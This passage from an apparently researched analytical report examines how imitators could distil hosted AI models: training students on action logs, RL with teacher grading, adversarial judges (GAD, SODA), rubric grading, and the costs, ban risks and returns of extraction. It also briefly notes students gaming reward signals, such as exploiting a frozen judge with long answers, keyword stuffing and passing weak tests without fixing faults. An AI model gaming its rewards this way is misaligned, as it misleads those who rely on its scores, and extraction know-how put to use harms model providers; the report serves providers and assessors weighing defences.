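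Since each student started as an exact copy of its teacher, the experiment shows that actions are enough to steer an ability the student already has, but not that they can supply a new one. The more useful finding is that written reasoning still helped mainly in the early turns. After further training, the model could choose whether to reason in text before each search. On one set of questions that require combining several facts, it did so in 56% of first turns and 7% of turns from the fifth onwards. Five of the six question sets broadly followed this pattern, and in the sixth the model reasoned most at the second turn. For this kind of work, hiding the reasoning protects the opening plan better than the routine steps that follow. Jung and colleagues did not test mathematics or coding, where hard decisions may come at any point.

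Informative observations help for a related reason. *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) found that training agents to reason before acting also made them better at predicting the action from the prompt, before any reasoning. Partway through a task, the prompt includes everything the agent has seen so far, which may largely determine its next action. If a failed test's output includes the faulty line, a student can connect the failure to the edit that follows. A log of an agent drafting a business plan offers much weaker clues, because nothing the agent reads determines the next paragraph.

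If a task can be repeated, the imitator can collect several attempts and keep the good ones. Lù and Reddy's student scored 41.5% when trained on successful attempts alone, but 37.0% when failed attempts were added, despite the additional data. Failures can still be useful if the log shows how the agent recovered. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that keeping only clean successes can remove examples of diagnosis and repair. A buyer therefore benefits from logs that include mistakes, provided they also record how each task turned out.

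A customer with live access can also ask the hosted model what it would do in situations the student has reached, which is the remedy described earlier for mistakes that build up over a long task. *ActionOPD* (2026) trained students this way using only the teacher's ordinary output, and raised their average score on four tests by 3.3 to 6.9 points.

Evidence is mixed on whether a more capable student needs the reasoning less. With the open teacher on AppWorld, the 32-billion-weight student kept a much larger share of its gain than the smaller one when trained on actions alone. With Luna, both students gained just over two-thirds as much from actions alone as from actions and summaries together. None of the students in these experiments had more than 32 billion weights. An imitator who started with the best open model would learn little from logs of routine work that model can already do,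 and would want the hosted model's record on tasks the open model fails. The hidden reasoning is likely to matter most on those tasks, and none of these studies measured how much a strong student learns from actions there.

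## Judging what reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning (RL) avoids much of the problem of missing reasoning because it rewards the student for good results, even if its reasoning differs from the teacher's. Hiding the reasoning is therefore a weaker defence against RL than against imitation. The hosted model's visible output can still help the imitator, to a degree that depends on how the imitator uses it.

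### How a student finds its own reasoning

In the earlier notation, x is the situation, z is the reasoning and a is the action. If q stands for the student's own probabilities, RL tries to make this average reward as large as possible:

Σ q(z | x) · q(a | x, z) · r(x, a)

The sum covers every reasoning text and every action. The reward r depends only on the situation and the action, for instance whether a patch passes the tests. The teacher's reasoning does not appear in the formula. Training makes the student more likely to write whatever reasoning tends to end in a passing patch.

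Researchers often do this with a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The student makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the software compares each attempt's reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose a student tries the billing fault 16 times and passes the tests twice. Each success gets an A of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all 16 attempts fail, every A is zero and the student learns nothing from the task.

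The student's starting ability is therefore very important. If a student succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of its groups of 16 will contain a success. At a success rate of 1%, the figure is 15%, and at 10% it is 81%. Developers remove tasks a model has little chance of solving for the same reason. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team discarded any query involving images if an early version of its strongest model failed all 16 attempts.

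STaR (the Self-Taught Reasoner), a 2022 method, is a simpler relative of RL. The model attempts each question, keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer, trains on it by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and repeats. For questions it got wrong, it sees the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. Lee, Lee and colleagues found that reasoning written towards a known answer can make a capable model worse, so this last step is a risk for stronger students.

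### Four uses for a teacher's output

An imitator using RL can use a hosted model's output as examples to train the student on first, as reference answers, as grades for the student's attempts, or as training data for the imitator's own judge.

Before RL starts, the student trains by SFT on examples of the teacher's work until it succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts. If this raises its success rate from 1% to 10%, more than five times as many tasks produce a useful signal. All the difficulties of imitating actions without seeing the reasoning still apply at this stage, but the student only has to succeed occasionally.

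A program can use the teacher's answers as a reference and reward the student whenever its answer matches. This doesn't require the teacher's hidden reasoning, but the teacher's mistakes make some rewards wrong. If the teacher gets a fifth of the problems wrong, the student gets no reward for solving those problems correctly. The method also needs answers that a program can compare. Two correct patches to the billing program will rarely match word for word, so the imitator needs tests instead, and a customer that already has good tests doesn't need the teacher's answers for scoring.

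If the teacher grades the attempts, it can reward work that no simple program can check. It has to see every new attempt, though, which takes far more requests than collecting its answers once. Suppose an imitator has 10,000 tasks, makes 16 attempts at each, and goes through the whole set five times:

10,000 × 16 × 5 = 800,000 grades

Collecting one finished output per task takes only 10,000 requests, and the imitator can reuse those outputs on every pass.

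| Use of the teacher | Teacher outputs needed | Possible with bought logs? |
|---|---|---|
| First examples | 10,000 | Yes |
| Reference answers | 10,000 | Yes, if a program can compare answers |
| Grades on attempts | 800,000 | No |
| Samples for a learned judge | 10,000 | Yes |

Grading also requires access throughout the training run, because the student produces its attempts as it trains. A provider that notices the traffic can therefore cut it off partway, but it can't stop an imitator from using outputs it has already stored.

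### Training a judge to recognise the teacher

The imitator can avoid most of those requests by training its own judge to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, call this Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). The judge D gives every answer a score. For a prompt x, with teacher's answer y and student's answer G(x), the two models compete over the average value of

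−log σ(D(y) − D(G(x)))

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ). If the judge scores the teacher's answer 2 points above the student's, this comes to 0.13, and if it scores them equally, 0.69. The judge's training pushes the value down by widening the margin. The student's training pushes it up by producing answers that the judge scores more highly.

The researchers carried this out in three stages:

1. They collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a set of real conversations between people and chatbots.
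2. The student trained on those answers by SFT for one pass. Meanwhile the judge, a copy of the student with an extra output for the score, learned to tell the two sources apart.
3. For two more passes, the student wrote eight answers to each prompt and received the judge's scores as rewards. The judge kept training on the student's new answers.

In the last stage, the judge scored about 3.2 million student answers without another request to GPT-5-Chat. The researchers had to keep training the judge. When they froze it, the student learned to exploit it after about 300 updates and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

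GPT-4o rated each student answer, and a reference answer it had written itself, out of ten. The reported score is the student's share of the two ratings combined, so 50 means the two answers were equally good. On LMSYS-Chat, Qwen2.5-14B, the largest student, scored 50.0 before it saw any of GPT-5-Chat's answers, 50.6 after ordinary SFT on them, and 52.1 after GAD. GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7, so Ye and colleagues reasonably describe the GAD student and its teacher as comparable on this test. But the original gap between them was small, only about half a point out of ten if the reference answer got 8.

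### Chat ratings and hard tasks

A test can't measure how much of the teacher's ability a student has acquired if a 14-billion-weight model nearly ties with GPT-5-Chat before distillation. Both models can answer most chat prompts acceptably, so the rating depends largely on presentation. The GAD student's answers averaged 439 tokens, against 322 before distillation and 329 for the teacher, so some of its advantage may have come from writing more.

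Ratings also depend heavily on which model does the rating. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the same answers. One untrained student scored 48.5 when Qwen2.5-72B was the rater and 39.1 when the newer Qwen3.5-27B was. That 9.4-point difference is far larger than any gain in the GAD experiments.

*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, because it tested students trained on chat with mathematics problems that have checkable answers. GAD raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's chat rating from 41.9 to 46.1, but the model's score on MATH-500 fell from 46.4% to 44.0%. A fall of that size on 500 problems could be chance, but there was clearly no improvement to match the higher chat rating. Only 3.4% of the training prompts involved mathematics,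 so this is a poor test of whether GAD can teach the subject, though it does show that chat ratings can rise without any gain in mathematics.

Ma and colleagues' theory helps explain why. They prove that, for a fixed set of student answers, an ideal judge's score is

log [teacher's probability of the answer / student's probability of it] + a constant for each prompt

The student therefore earns more reward for text the teacher is more likely to write. On a hard problem, a correct solution in an unusual style may score lower than a wrong one in the teacher's style.

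### Later versions of the adversarial method

In April 2026 Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, replaced the judge with a fixed comparison. They recorded the untrained student's answer to each prompt, warmed the student up on the teacher's answers, and then trained it to prefer the teacher's answer y⁺ to its own old answer y⁻ by minimising

−log σ( β · [ log q(y⁺)/q_w(y⁺) − log q(y⁻)/q_w(y⁻) ] )

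Here q_w is the student just after the warm-up, and β controls how far the student may move away from it. The student makes no new attempts during training, so this is only a partial substitute for RL. SODA matched or beat GAD's chat ratings in 15 of 16 comparisons, with an average gain of 0.9 points. It also cut training from about 40 hours to 4 on eight H100 processors.

The 3-billion-weight Qwen student scored 49.2 when its original answers served as the rejected examples, but 47.8 when the researchers replaced them with fresh ones after 200 updates. By then the student's answers were no longer reliably worse than the teacher's. Chen and colleagues expect the same problem with untrained students of about 72 billion weights or more, whose answers may already rival the teacher's. This limits the risk from SODA, since a competitor trying to match the leading hosted models would probably start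 with an open model at least that large.

Two papers from September 2026 corrected flaws in GAD's judge. The judge is trained to separate the teacher's answers from the student's, but GRPO depends on how it ranks the student's answers against one another. Cui and colleagues prove that, for a given average score, the judge's loss is lowest when it scores all the student's answers to a prompt identically. GRPO then divides tiny differences in score by an equally tiny standard deviation, which magnifies the noise. About 8.5% of GAD's groups had this problem throughout training. The researchers added a penalty for scores that were too close together and amplified the larger differences. This reduced the share of affected groups to under 2% and raised a 3-billion-weight student's chat rating from 48.4 to 50.2. The smaller student's MATH-500 score rose to 49.6%, slightly above the 46.4% it scored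 before training.

Ma and colleagues addressed a different flaw. A judge trained only on the latest answers can lose the ability to recognize mistakes the student used to make, so they filled half of each training batch with comparisons from earlier in the run. This raised average ratings by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD, depending on the student and the rating model, and their method scored higher than GAD in all 24 comparisons. The gains over the untrained students ranged from 1.7 to 5.3 points. There is fairly good evidence that these corrections make GAD more reliable, but nearly all of it still consists of chat ratings.

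### Grading attempts with a rubric

A teacher that grades the attempts itself can be much more useful on hard problems. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (first published in May 2026), Hong, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.2-chat solve each training problem four times. GPT-5.2-chat then compared its solutions with eight attempts by the student and wrote a rubric of 4 to 12 weighted criteria that the attempts tended to fail. It then marked each attempt against the rubric without being told which model had written the attempt. The reward was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

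In one example, the student had to find out whether n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 can ever be a multiple of 2024. It can't, because the first three terms equal n(n+1)(n+2), which is always even, so the whole expression is odd. One attempt factorised the terms correctly but didn't finish the argument, and it earned 17 of 22 points, or 0.77. Another made up a derivation and guessed 337, earning 5 of 22, or 0.23. Scoring with a rubric leaves less room for neat presentation to make up for bad mathematics. When the model gave a single overall score instead, the two attempts got 0.70 and 0.55.

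The student was Qwen3-4B, an open model that can answer directly or reason at length first. These are its scores on AIME 2024, a 30-problem math competition, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem. GPT-5.2-chat scored 80.8%.

| Training | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 70.4% |
| GAD | 27.5% | 70.7% |
| Overall score from the teacher | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Rubric from the teacher | 65.0% | 75.4% |

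GAD barely helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that the judge could distinguish a weak student's outputs from the teacher's too easily, so it gave all the student's attempts similarly low scores.

The untrained student already scored 70.4% when allowed to think, so most of the rise from 24.2% to 65.0% came from getting it to use an ability it already had. With thinking on, rubric training added an average of 6.4 points across four mathematics competitions and closed about two-thirds of the gap to GPT-5.2-chat. On the science test GPQA-Diamond, where the student was 25 points behind, it added 1.5 points. Perhaps practice helped the student work through problems but couldn't supply scientific knowledge it lacked.

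Qwen3-30B-A3B, a free open model, was almost as good a teacher as GPT-5.2-chat. With thinking off, the student averaged 45.9% over the four competitions when Qwen3-30B-A3B supplied the solutions, rubrics and marks, and 49.3% when GPT-5.2-chat did. The researchers left out the most obvious comparison, RL that rewards the student for matching the known answers to the training problems. The experiment therefore can't show that the imitator needed a teacher at all, at least for mathematics with an answer key.

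The rubric's quality depended on having several teacher solutions to each problem. With only one solution per problem, the student scored 47.1% on AIME 2024, below the 60.8% it reached with rubrics that GPT-5.2-chat wrote from the problem alone. A rubric based on a single solution probably penalises other valid approaches. Bought logs usually contain one run of each task, so they would suit this method poorly.

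It also takes many requests. Each of about 17,000 problems required four solutions, one rubric and eight rounds of marking, for a total of roughly 221,000 requests, more than 60% of them for marking. An imitator could use a free model for the marking, though Hong and colleagues didn't test a hosted teacher with a free marker.

### On-policy distillation with token probabilities

A laboratory that owns the teacher can give the student much more detailed feedback. In the usual form of on-policy distillation, the student writes an attempt and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens. Training reduces the average over the student's attempts of

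Σ [log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

where q is the student's probability for each token and p is the teacher's. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher 5%, that token adds 2.3 to the sum. An attempt of 1,000 tokens produces 1,000 such comparisons, while ordinary RL might produce a single pass or fail.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares RL with on-policy distillation on the same student, a model with 8 billion weights that had already been trained on larger models' answers. RL took 17,920 GPU hours and raised the student's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6%. On-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU hours and raised it to 74.4%. These figures don't include the compute used to build the teacher. Alibaba later used distillation for the smaller Qwen3-VL models too.

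The Qwen team also measured the share of problems the student solved at least once in 64 attempts. RL left this share at 90.0%, which suggests that RL made the student more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Distillation raised the share to 93.3%. The team concluded that the teacher's probabilities had widened the range of solutions the student could find, but the increase was only one problem out of 30.

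Text-only access rules out this method, because it needs the teacher's probabilities for tokens that the student wrote. Imitators can still use it with open models, since they can compute the probabilities from the weights. They may not lose much when the provider of a hosted model withholds these probabilities. Hong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the teacher, and the student averaged 32.8% on the four competitions when trained with token probabilities and 45.9% when trained with rubrics.

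The teacher's probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. A correct attempt got a higher average log-probability than a wrong one only 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, while the rubric ranked the correct attempt higher 90% of the time. The result comes from one pair of models with thinking off, and a related method did worse than its inventors had reported. The result also conflicts somewhat with the Qwen team's experience, so providers should still withhold probabilities, but they shouldn't assume that doing so makes text-only RL harmless.

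### The dispute over distillation during RL

Commentators disagree about how much this happens in practice. In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (July 2026), Ben Thompson argued that distillation had become a bigger advantage for Chinese laboratories over the previous year because RL had become more important. He wrote that they can use leading American models as teachers instead of building RL environments from scratch. An environment consists of the tasks, the software in which the student acts, and a way to score the result.

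Nathan Lambert disagreed in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models*. He wrote that Chinese laboratories do not use Claude Fable or the other strongest models as teachers during RL, because it would cost too much and model graders are too unreliable to give a large improvement. He acknowledged Anthropic's report that its models had been used in something like an RL pipeline, but thought the samples were too few to matter much.

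Lambert thinks distillation matters mainly in SFT and in the later stages of pre-training, where it gives a model its first reasoning habits. The datasets contain about a million prompts, and good prompts are often harder to get than answers. A smaller model is sometimes a better teacher than the strongest one, and open projects have struggled to update their training methods to use stronger teachers. He believes distillation contributes less to final performance than it used to, because developers now do much more RL after it. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, similarly describes distilled data as mostly a cold start and attributes the large gains to RL with checkable rewards.

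The evidence supports Lambert's view of how laboratories use the teacher. In the example above, grading every attempt took 80 times as many requests as collecting answers, and in Hong and colleagues' experiment GPT-5.2-chat was only slightly more useful than a free model. Thompson doesn't explain how a teacher would replace an environment, although a strong model could help write tasks and tests. His example is Thinking Machines, an American company that uses Chinese models to get past the cold start in RL, the use Lambert considers most important. But the cost objection applies mainly to the largest training runs, since Hong and colleagues were able to make about 221,000 requests in an academic project.

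It's harder to say whether distillation matters more or less overall than it did a year ago. Nobody has published a measurement for a leading model, and distillation's share of final performance may be the wrong thing to measure. A few thousand initial examples might contribute little directly, yet determine whether RL can start at all in a new field. Lambert thinks a first set of answers from a leading model would be particularly useful for CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead.

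Lambert also claims that SFT data would be very hard to train on without the teacher's actual reasoning, which laboratories have obtained by getting around the providers' restrictions. If he is right, hiding the reasoning effectively protects against the use of distillation that matters most. But he probably overstates the difficulty for agent work. Kopiczko and colleagues' students improved substantially after training only on GPT-5.6 Luna's actions, because they could already reason and kept doing so. Such a student could go on to RL without seeing the teacher's reasoning, though none of these studies tested training on actions followed by RL with a strong student.

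### What RL needs in order to work

RL works best when a program can check the result, as with mathematics problems that have known answers or software faults that have good tests. If the tests are weak, the student may learn to pass them without fixing the fault. A student can also exploit a rubric, although Hong and colleagues found that theirs gained marks through tricks such as keyword stuffing in fewer than 2% of attempts, mainly early in training.

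The imitator also needs an environment it can reset and run many times. If each of the 10,000 tasks in the earlier example took 40 steps, as the billing task did, the student's 800,000 attempts would involve 32 million commands. A direct customer usually has such an environment, but a buyer of logs doesn't.

Reinforcement learning works only if the student sometimes succeeds, so the hosted model's first examples matter most for tasks that open models almost never complete. An assessor can estimate how common these tasks are with fairly little compute by running a strong open model 16 times on each task in a sample of the customer's tasks and counting how many it never solves.

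The computing required varies widely. Training the 14-billion-weight student with GAD took about 480 GPU hours, while RL on the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model took 17,920. Long agent tasks need even more. At 34,000 tokens per attempt, the student would write about 27 billion tokens over the 800,000 attempts, besides reading all the files and test results. A small company could afford the GAD run, but probably not RL on long tasks with one of the largest open models.

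These conditions are hardest to meet for work that no program can score, such as a consultancy's strategy report. The imitator would need people or a strong model to judge every attempt. If it used the hosted model as the judge, it would have to send grading requests throughout the training run, which would give the provider far more chances to notice than collecting finished reports once would.

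## Estimating what an extraction attempt costs and returns

An imitator who could copy a useful part of a hosted model may still decide that copying it isn't worth the money. An assessor can estimate most of the cost from published prices. The return is much harder to estimate, because it depends on what else the imitator could have done with the same money and time.

### The cost formula

The cost of an attempt is approximately

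C = N × [I × pᵢ + (H + V) × pₒ] + E + F + T + L

N is the number of tasks the imitator gives the hosted model. Each task uses I input tokens at price pᵢ, and H hidden and V visible output tokens at price pₒ. E is the cost of obtaining tasks and building environments to run them in, F is the cost of checking and filtering the results, and T is the cost of training, including experiments that fail. L is the expected loss from being cut off or penalised.

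The agent in the billing task writes 34,000 output tokens, 4,000 of them visible. At an assumed price of $25 per million output tokens, the output costs the company $0.85, or about $212 per million visible tokens. 100,000 such tasks would cost $85,000. The other rows use current list prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

| Model | Output price per million | One task, before input | Per million visible tokens | 100,000 tasks |
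|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed price | $25 | $0.85 | $212 | $85,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | $1.36 | $340 | $136,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $0.68 | $170 | $68,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 | $0.34 | $85 | $34,000 |

Input can cost an agent's customer almost as much as output, because the customer's software resends the whole conversation with each request. Suppose the billing conversation starts at 5,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000: 750 hidden tokens, 100 visible ones and 1,150 that the command returned. The 40 requests then contain 1.76 million input tokens in total, which would cost $14.08 at Fable 5.2's ordinary input price of $8 per million.

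In practice the customer pays far less, because Anthropic lets it store the conversation for reuse. Storing text for five minutes costs $10 per million tokens, and reading it back costs $0.20 per million. This lowers the input cost to about $1.17 and the total for the task to $2.53, so 100,000 tasks would cost about $253,000. Without the discount, the estimate would be $1.5 million. OpenAI's billing formula also has a separate term for stored input.

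Anthropic's price list has an example of about the same size, a one-hour coding session with Opus 5.5 that uses 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens. It costs $0.58, or $0.43 if most of the input is read from cache.

Both companies also offer half-price processing to customers who can wait for their results. This suits an imitator collecting answers to separate questions, but is much less suitable for agents, because an agent needs the result of one command before choosing the next.

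### Paying for reasoning that stays hidden

Since Anthropic bills hidden reasoning as output, the price of a visible token is

pₒ × (H + V) / V

In the billing task, this makes each visible token cost 8.5 times the list price. If the imitator can use only the 600 tokens of the patch, the effective price is about $2,270 per million usable tokens at Fable 5.2's rate. With an open model, the imitator could train on all 34,000 tokens.

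The multiplier is larger on hard problems. If the agent needed 300,000 hidden tokens to produce the same 4,000 visible ones, the output would cost $12.16, or $3,040 per million visible tokens. That price could still be worth paying if no open model can fix the fault. Charging for hidden reasoning therefore makes imitation more expensive, but the increase is fairly modest and honest customers pay it too.

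A flat subscription can lower the cost of each task. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model as available on several subscription plans. According to Claude Fast's *Claude Fable 5 Price* (2026), a post on a third-party blog, the top individual plan covered the earlier Fable 5 for up to half of the subscriber's weekly limit, while users of the cheaper Pro plan paid by the token. Under a flat fee, an extra task costs nothing until the subscriber reaches the limit. If a $200 monthly plan allowed 400 billing tasks, each would cost $0.50, about a fifth of the price by the token. The usage limit would then be the main constraint, because 100,000 tasks would use up 250 monthly subscriptions.

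A provider could also charge by the task. At $5 per repaired fault, 100,000 repairs would cost the imitator $500,000, about twice as much as paying by the token. But the provider would then have to pay for the hidden reasoning, and could lose money if an imitator sent only the hardest faults, since each might cost more than $5 to repair.

All these prices overstate the cost for a company that needed the work done anyway, because it pays for the repairs and gets the records at no extra cost. If it sells the records, the buyer may pay far less than it would cost to produce them again. An assessor should therefore not count on token prices to deter a large customer that already has suitable records.

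### Costs beyond the queries

Failed attempts raise the cost of each successful trajectory. If 70% of the agent's patches pass the tests, the cost rises from $2.53 to $3.61. It rises to $12.65 on faults where the agent succeeds one time in five, even if those attempts are no longer than the others. The imitator also has to pay to run the tests, though this is usually cheap compared with the queries.

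Tasks and environments can easily cost more than the queries. If an imitator without a suitable log had to pay $10 to build and check each task, 100,000 tasks would cost $1 million. The $10 is illustrative, and the real cost per task could be close to zero for short programming exercises or hundreds of dollars for a realistic copy of a company's systems.

Training costs are easier to calculate. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

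cost = operations / (chip's peak speed × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The training cost estimate assumes Nvidia H800 chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and training that achieves 15% to 35% of the peak. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for every token. The visible record of the billing task, including what the commands returned, is about 55,000 tokens. Training a student with 32 billion weights for three passes over 100,000 such records would take about 3,600 chip-hours at 25% of peak speed and cost roughly $5,300 to $10,700, a small fraction of the cost of collecting the records.

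Reinforcement learning would add $27,000 to $54,000 at the same rental prices, if it took the 17,920 GPU hours that Alibaba spent on it for its 8-billion-weight Qwen3 student.

The imitator will also need several tries to find a training method that works. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. The figures were 22.6% for the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% for its competitor Z.ai, over slightly later periods. So the companies' total spending on this computing was about four to ten times the cost of the final runs. If the same ratio held for a distillation project, the 32-billion-weight student would cost about $24,000 to $110,000 to develop. A small project with a known method might need far fewer experiments than a company inventing its own.

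The expected loss, L, varies most between imitators, and is higher for one who needs the hosted model throughout an RL run than for one who only collects records. CNAS found that CloseAI, a Chinese reseller of access to American models, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses, so resellers like this evidently budget for closed accounts.

Legal penalties could cost much more than the queries. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish this kind of extraction, and CNAS has since called for export restrictions and financial sanctions. A 2% chance of losing $50 million in business would add $1 million to the expected cost, about four times the price of the queries. An international company with American customers has to take that seriously, but a small developer with no business in the United States may not.

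### The size of useful datasets

The queries that Zhang and colleagues sent to GPT-5.4 mini were among the cheaper ones, at $173.28 for 10,000, or about 1.7 cents each. Larger collections are still fairly inexpensive unless the imitator wants billions of visible tokens from one of the strongest models.

| Collection | Size | Approximate cost of buying as much |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' queries | 10,000 questions | $173 |
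| OpenThoughts-114k | 114,000 examples | $2,000 at the same price per question |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million examples | $21,000 at the same price per question |
| 100,000 billing tasks | 400 million visible tokens | $136,000 before input |
| DeepSeek R1's SFT data | 6.4 billion tokens | $2.2 million at $340 per million |
| Olmo 3's SFT data | 20 billion tokens | $6.8 million at $340 per million |

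The OpenThoughts sets are public collections of reasoning problems with solutions, so an imitator can download them instead of buying similar data. The R1 estimate that CNAS cites comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Olmo 3 is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The R1 comparison somewhat overstates how useful a hosted agent's output is to an imitator, because much of R1's data was written-out reasoning, which the agent's customer doesn't receive.

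One hundred thousand billing tasks would produce only a sixteenth as many visible tokens as R1's SFT data. That could still be enough to copy one skill, since the students described earlier improved at agent work after training on a few thousand trajectories or fewer. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that a dataset ten times larger than Olmo 3's would be very reasonable for a general-purpose model. Buying 200 billion visible tokens at $340 per million would cost $68 million, almost half of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on R&D computing over a year. List prices are therefore an obstacle to copying a broad range of skills from the strongest models, but they would hardly hinder someone copying a single narrow skill.

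### What the imitator saves

The return on extraction is the time and experiments it saves compared with the imitator's next best option:

net return = (value of the copy − C) − (value of the alternative − its cost)

A free open model may be an alternative to extraction. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, spending the $173 gave little or no advantage over using R1's free reasoning. Even an excellent copy would have returned almost nothing wherever R1 taught the student equally well. The return is larger when the hosted model can do something that no open model can.

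Hired experts are a more expensive alternative. A programmer who charges $100 to spend an hour repairing a fault and explaining the repair costs about 40 times as much as the hosted agent. But experts can solve problems that the agent can't, write down their reasoning and agree to its use in training. CNAS notes that China's industry for expert data and RL environments is less developed than that of the United States, and suggests that Chinese developers may rely on distillation partly for this reason.

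The imitator could also rely on its own RL, which extraction rarely replaces entirely. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that laboratories with less computing power will probably still have to build environments and do RL themselves, even if they distil. The hosted model's records save such a laboratory only the work of getting RL started.

Epoch AI tried to estimate the savings for laboratories with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. It guessed that distillation could reduce the computing needed to match a leading model several times over, but probably not tenfold. It expects larger savings for an imitator who wants only one narrow skill. The evidence for this is thin:

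- Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of the method, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit.
- OpenAI's distilled "mini" models appear to be several times smaller than the originals, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. On some other tests, the smaller models do much worse.
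- A Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition after distillation from R1, which scored 79.8%. A version with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9%.

The Qwen students learned from R1's visible reasoning, and a developer distilling its own model can use everything the model produces. A customer who sees only actions would probably save less.

The money at stake is still large compared with the cost of queries. If final training runs were 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million, about $109 million went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Avoiding a tenth of that would save about $11 million, over 40 times the price of 100,000 billing tasks. But much of the research is on things like model design and training efficiency, which a log of software repairs doesn't show.

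Denain and Wu looked for signs that followers save on experiments by learning from the leaders, in which case final runs should take up a larger share of their budgets. MiniMax's share was higher than OpenAI's, as expected, but Z.ai's was about the same as OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without the final runs of its video models, although that figure is too low because Denain and Wu could not remove the other spending on those models. With only three companies and such uncertain estimates, the comparison provides little evidence of how much extraction saves.

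For some laboratories, the price of the queries understates their value. Lambert points out that a company that can't buy enough chips can use a hosted model for extra computing. It pays as it goes, without a long commitment to a data centre, and can keep its own chips for experiments and RL. An American company with plenty of chips benefits much less.

### Falling prices and quick obsolescence

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

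This helps an imitator who is willing to wait, because at that rate records that cost $253,000 today would cost about $19,000 in a year from an equally capable model. But the price of the best model available falls more slowly, because each new release is also more capable. Anthropic cut its output price by only 20% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, from $50 to $40 per million tokens. An imitator therefore gets a large discount only on abilities that many models already have, and pays close to full price for those that are still scarce.

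The same trend reduces what a copy is worth. If an imitator takes six months to collect the data, train the student and release it, then at the average rate of decline the price of the copied ability will fall to about 28% of its starting level. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall faster just after a model first reaches a given score, by 66% a quarter, which would leave about 12% of the original price after six months. If the imitator finished in three months, the price would be 34% to 53% of the original, depending on the rate. A delay of a few months can therefore matter more for a commercial copy than the total cost of the queries.

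The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks falling prices make open models less of a threat to the leading companies than they appear. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), he argues that those companies keep making each level of performance cheaper as well as releasing better models, so a copy of last year's model has to compete with a cheaper hosted one. That is a good argument about sales, but copies may be one reason prices fall. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology remove it. If extraction produces competitors sooner, it shortens the time a provider can charge that premium.

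The 13-fold figure also comes from tests of mathematics, science and games, and the price of finished agent work may well fall more slowly. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one that found prices falling about 25-fold a year on MATH-500 but only threefold on AIME 2024. At the threefold rate, the market price would still be 58% of the original when a copy was released six months later, so an assessor should try several rates.

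A copy can also be useful after it is no longer worth selling. The imitator can use it to generate training examples for its next model, or as the starting point for RL. A laboratory that extracts a model only to sell a cheap coding agent loses most of the benefit when prices fall, but one that learned how to train better agents keeps some of it.

### The provider's trade-off

A provider gains very little from selling to a known imitator. One hundred thousand billing tasks bring in about $253,000 before the cost of running the model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $250,000 every three and a half minutes. Losing even one day's lead could easily cost a provider more than the sale brings in. CNAS also concludes that helping a competitor costs more than the campaign's fees bring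 in.

That settles what to do about an imitator the provider has identified. It doesn't settle which products to sell, because a restriction on a product also affects all its honest customers. For each form of access, the provider can compare

profit from sales − (probability of successful extraction × profit lost as a result)

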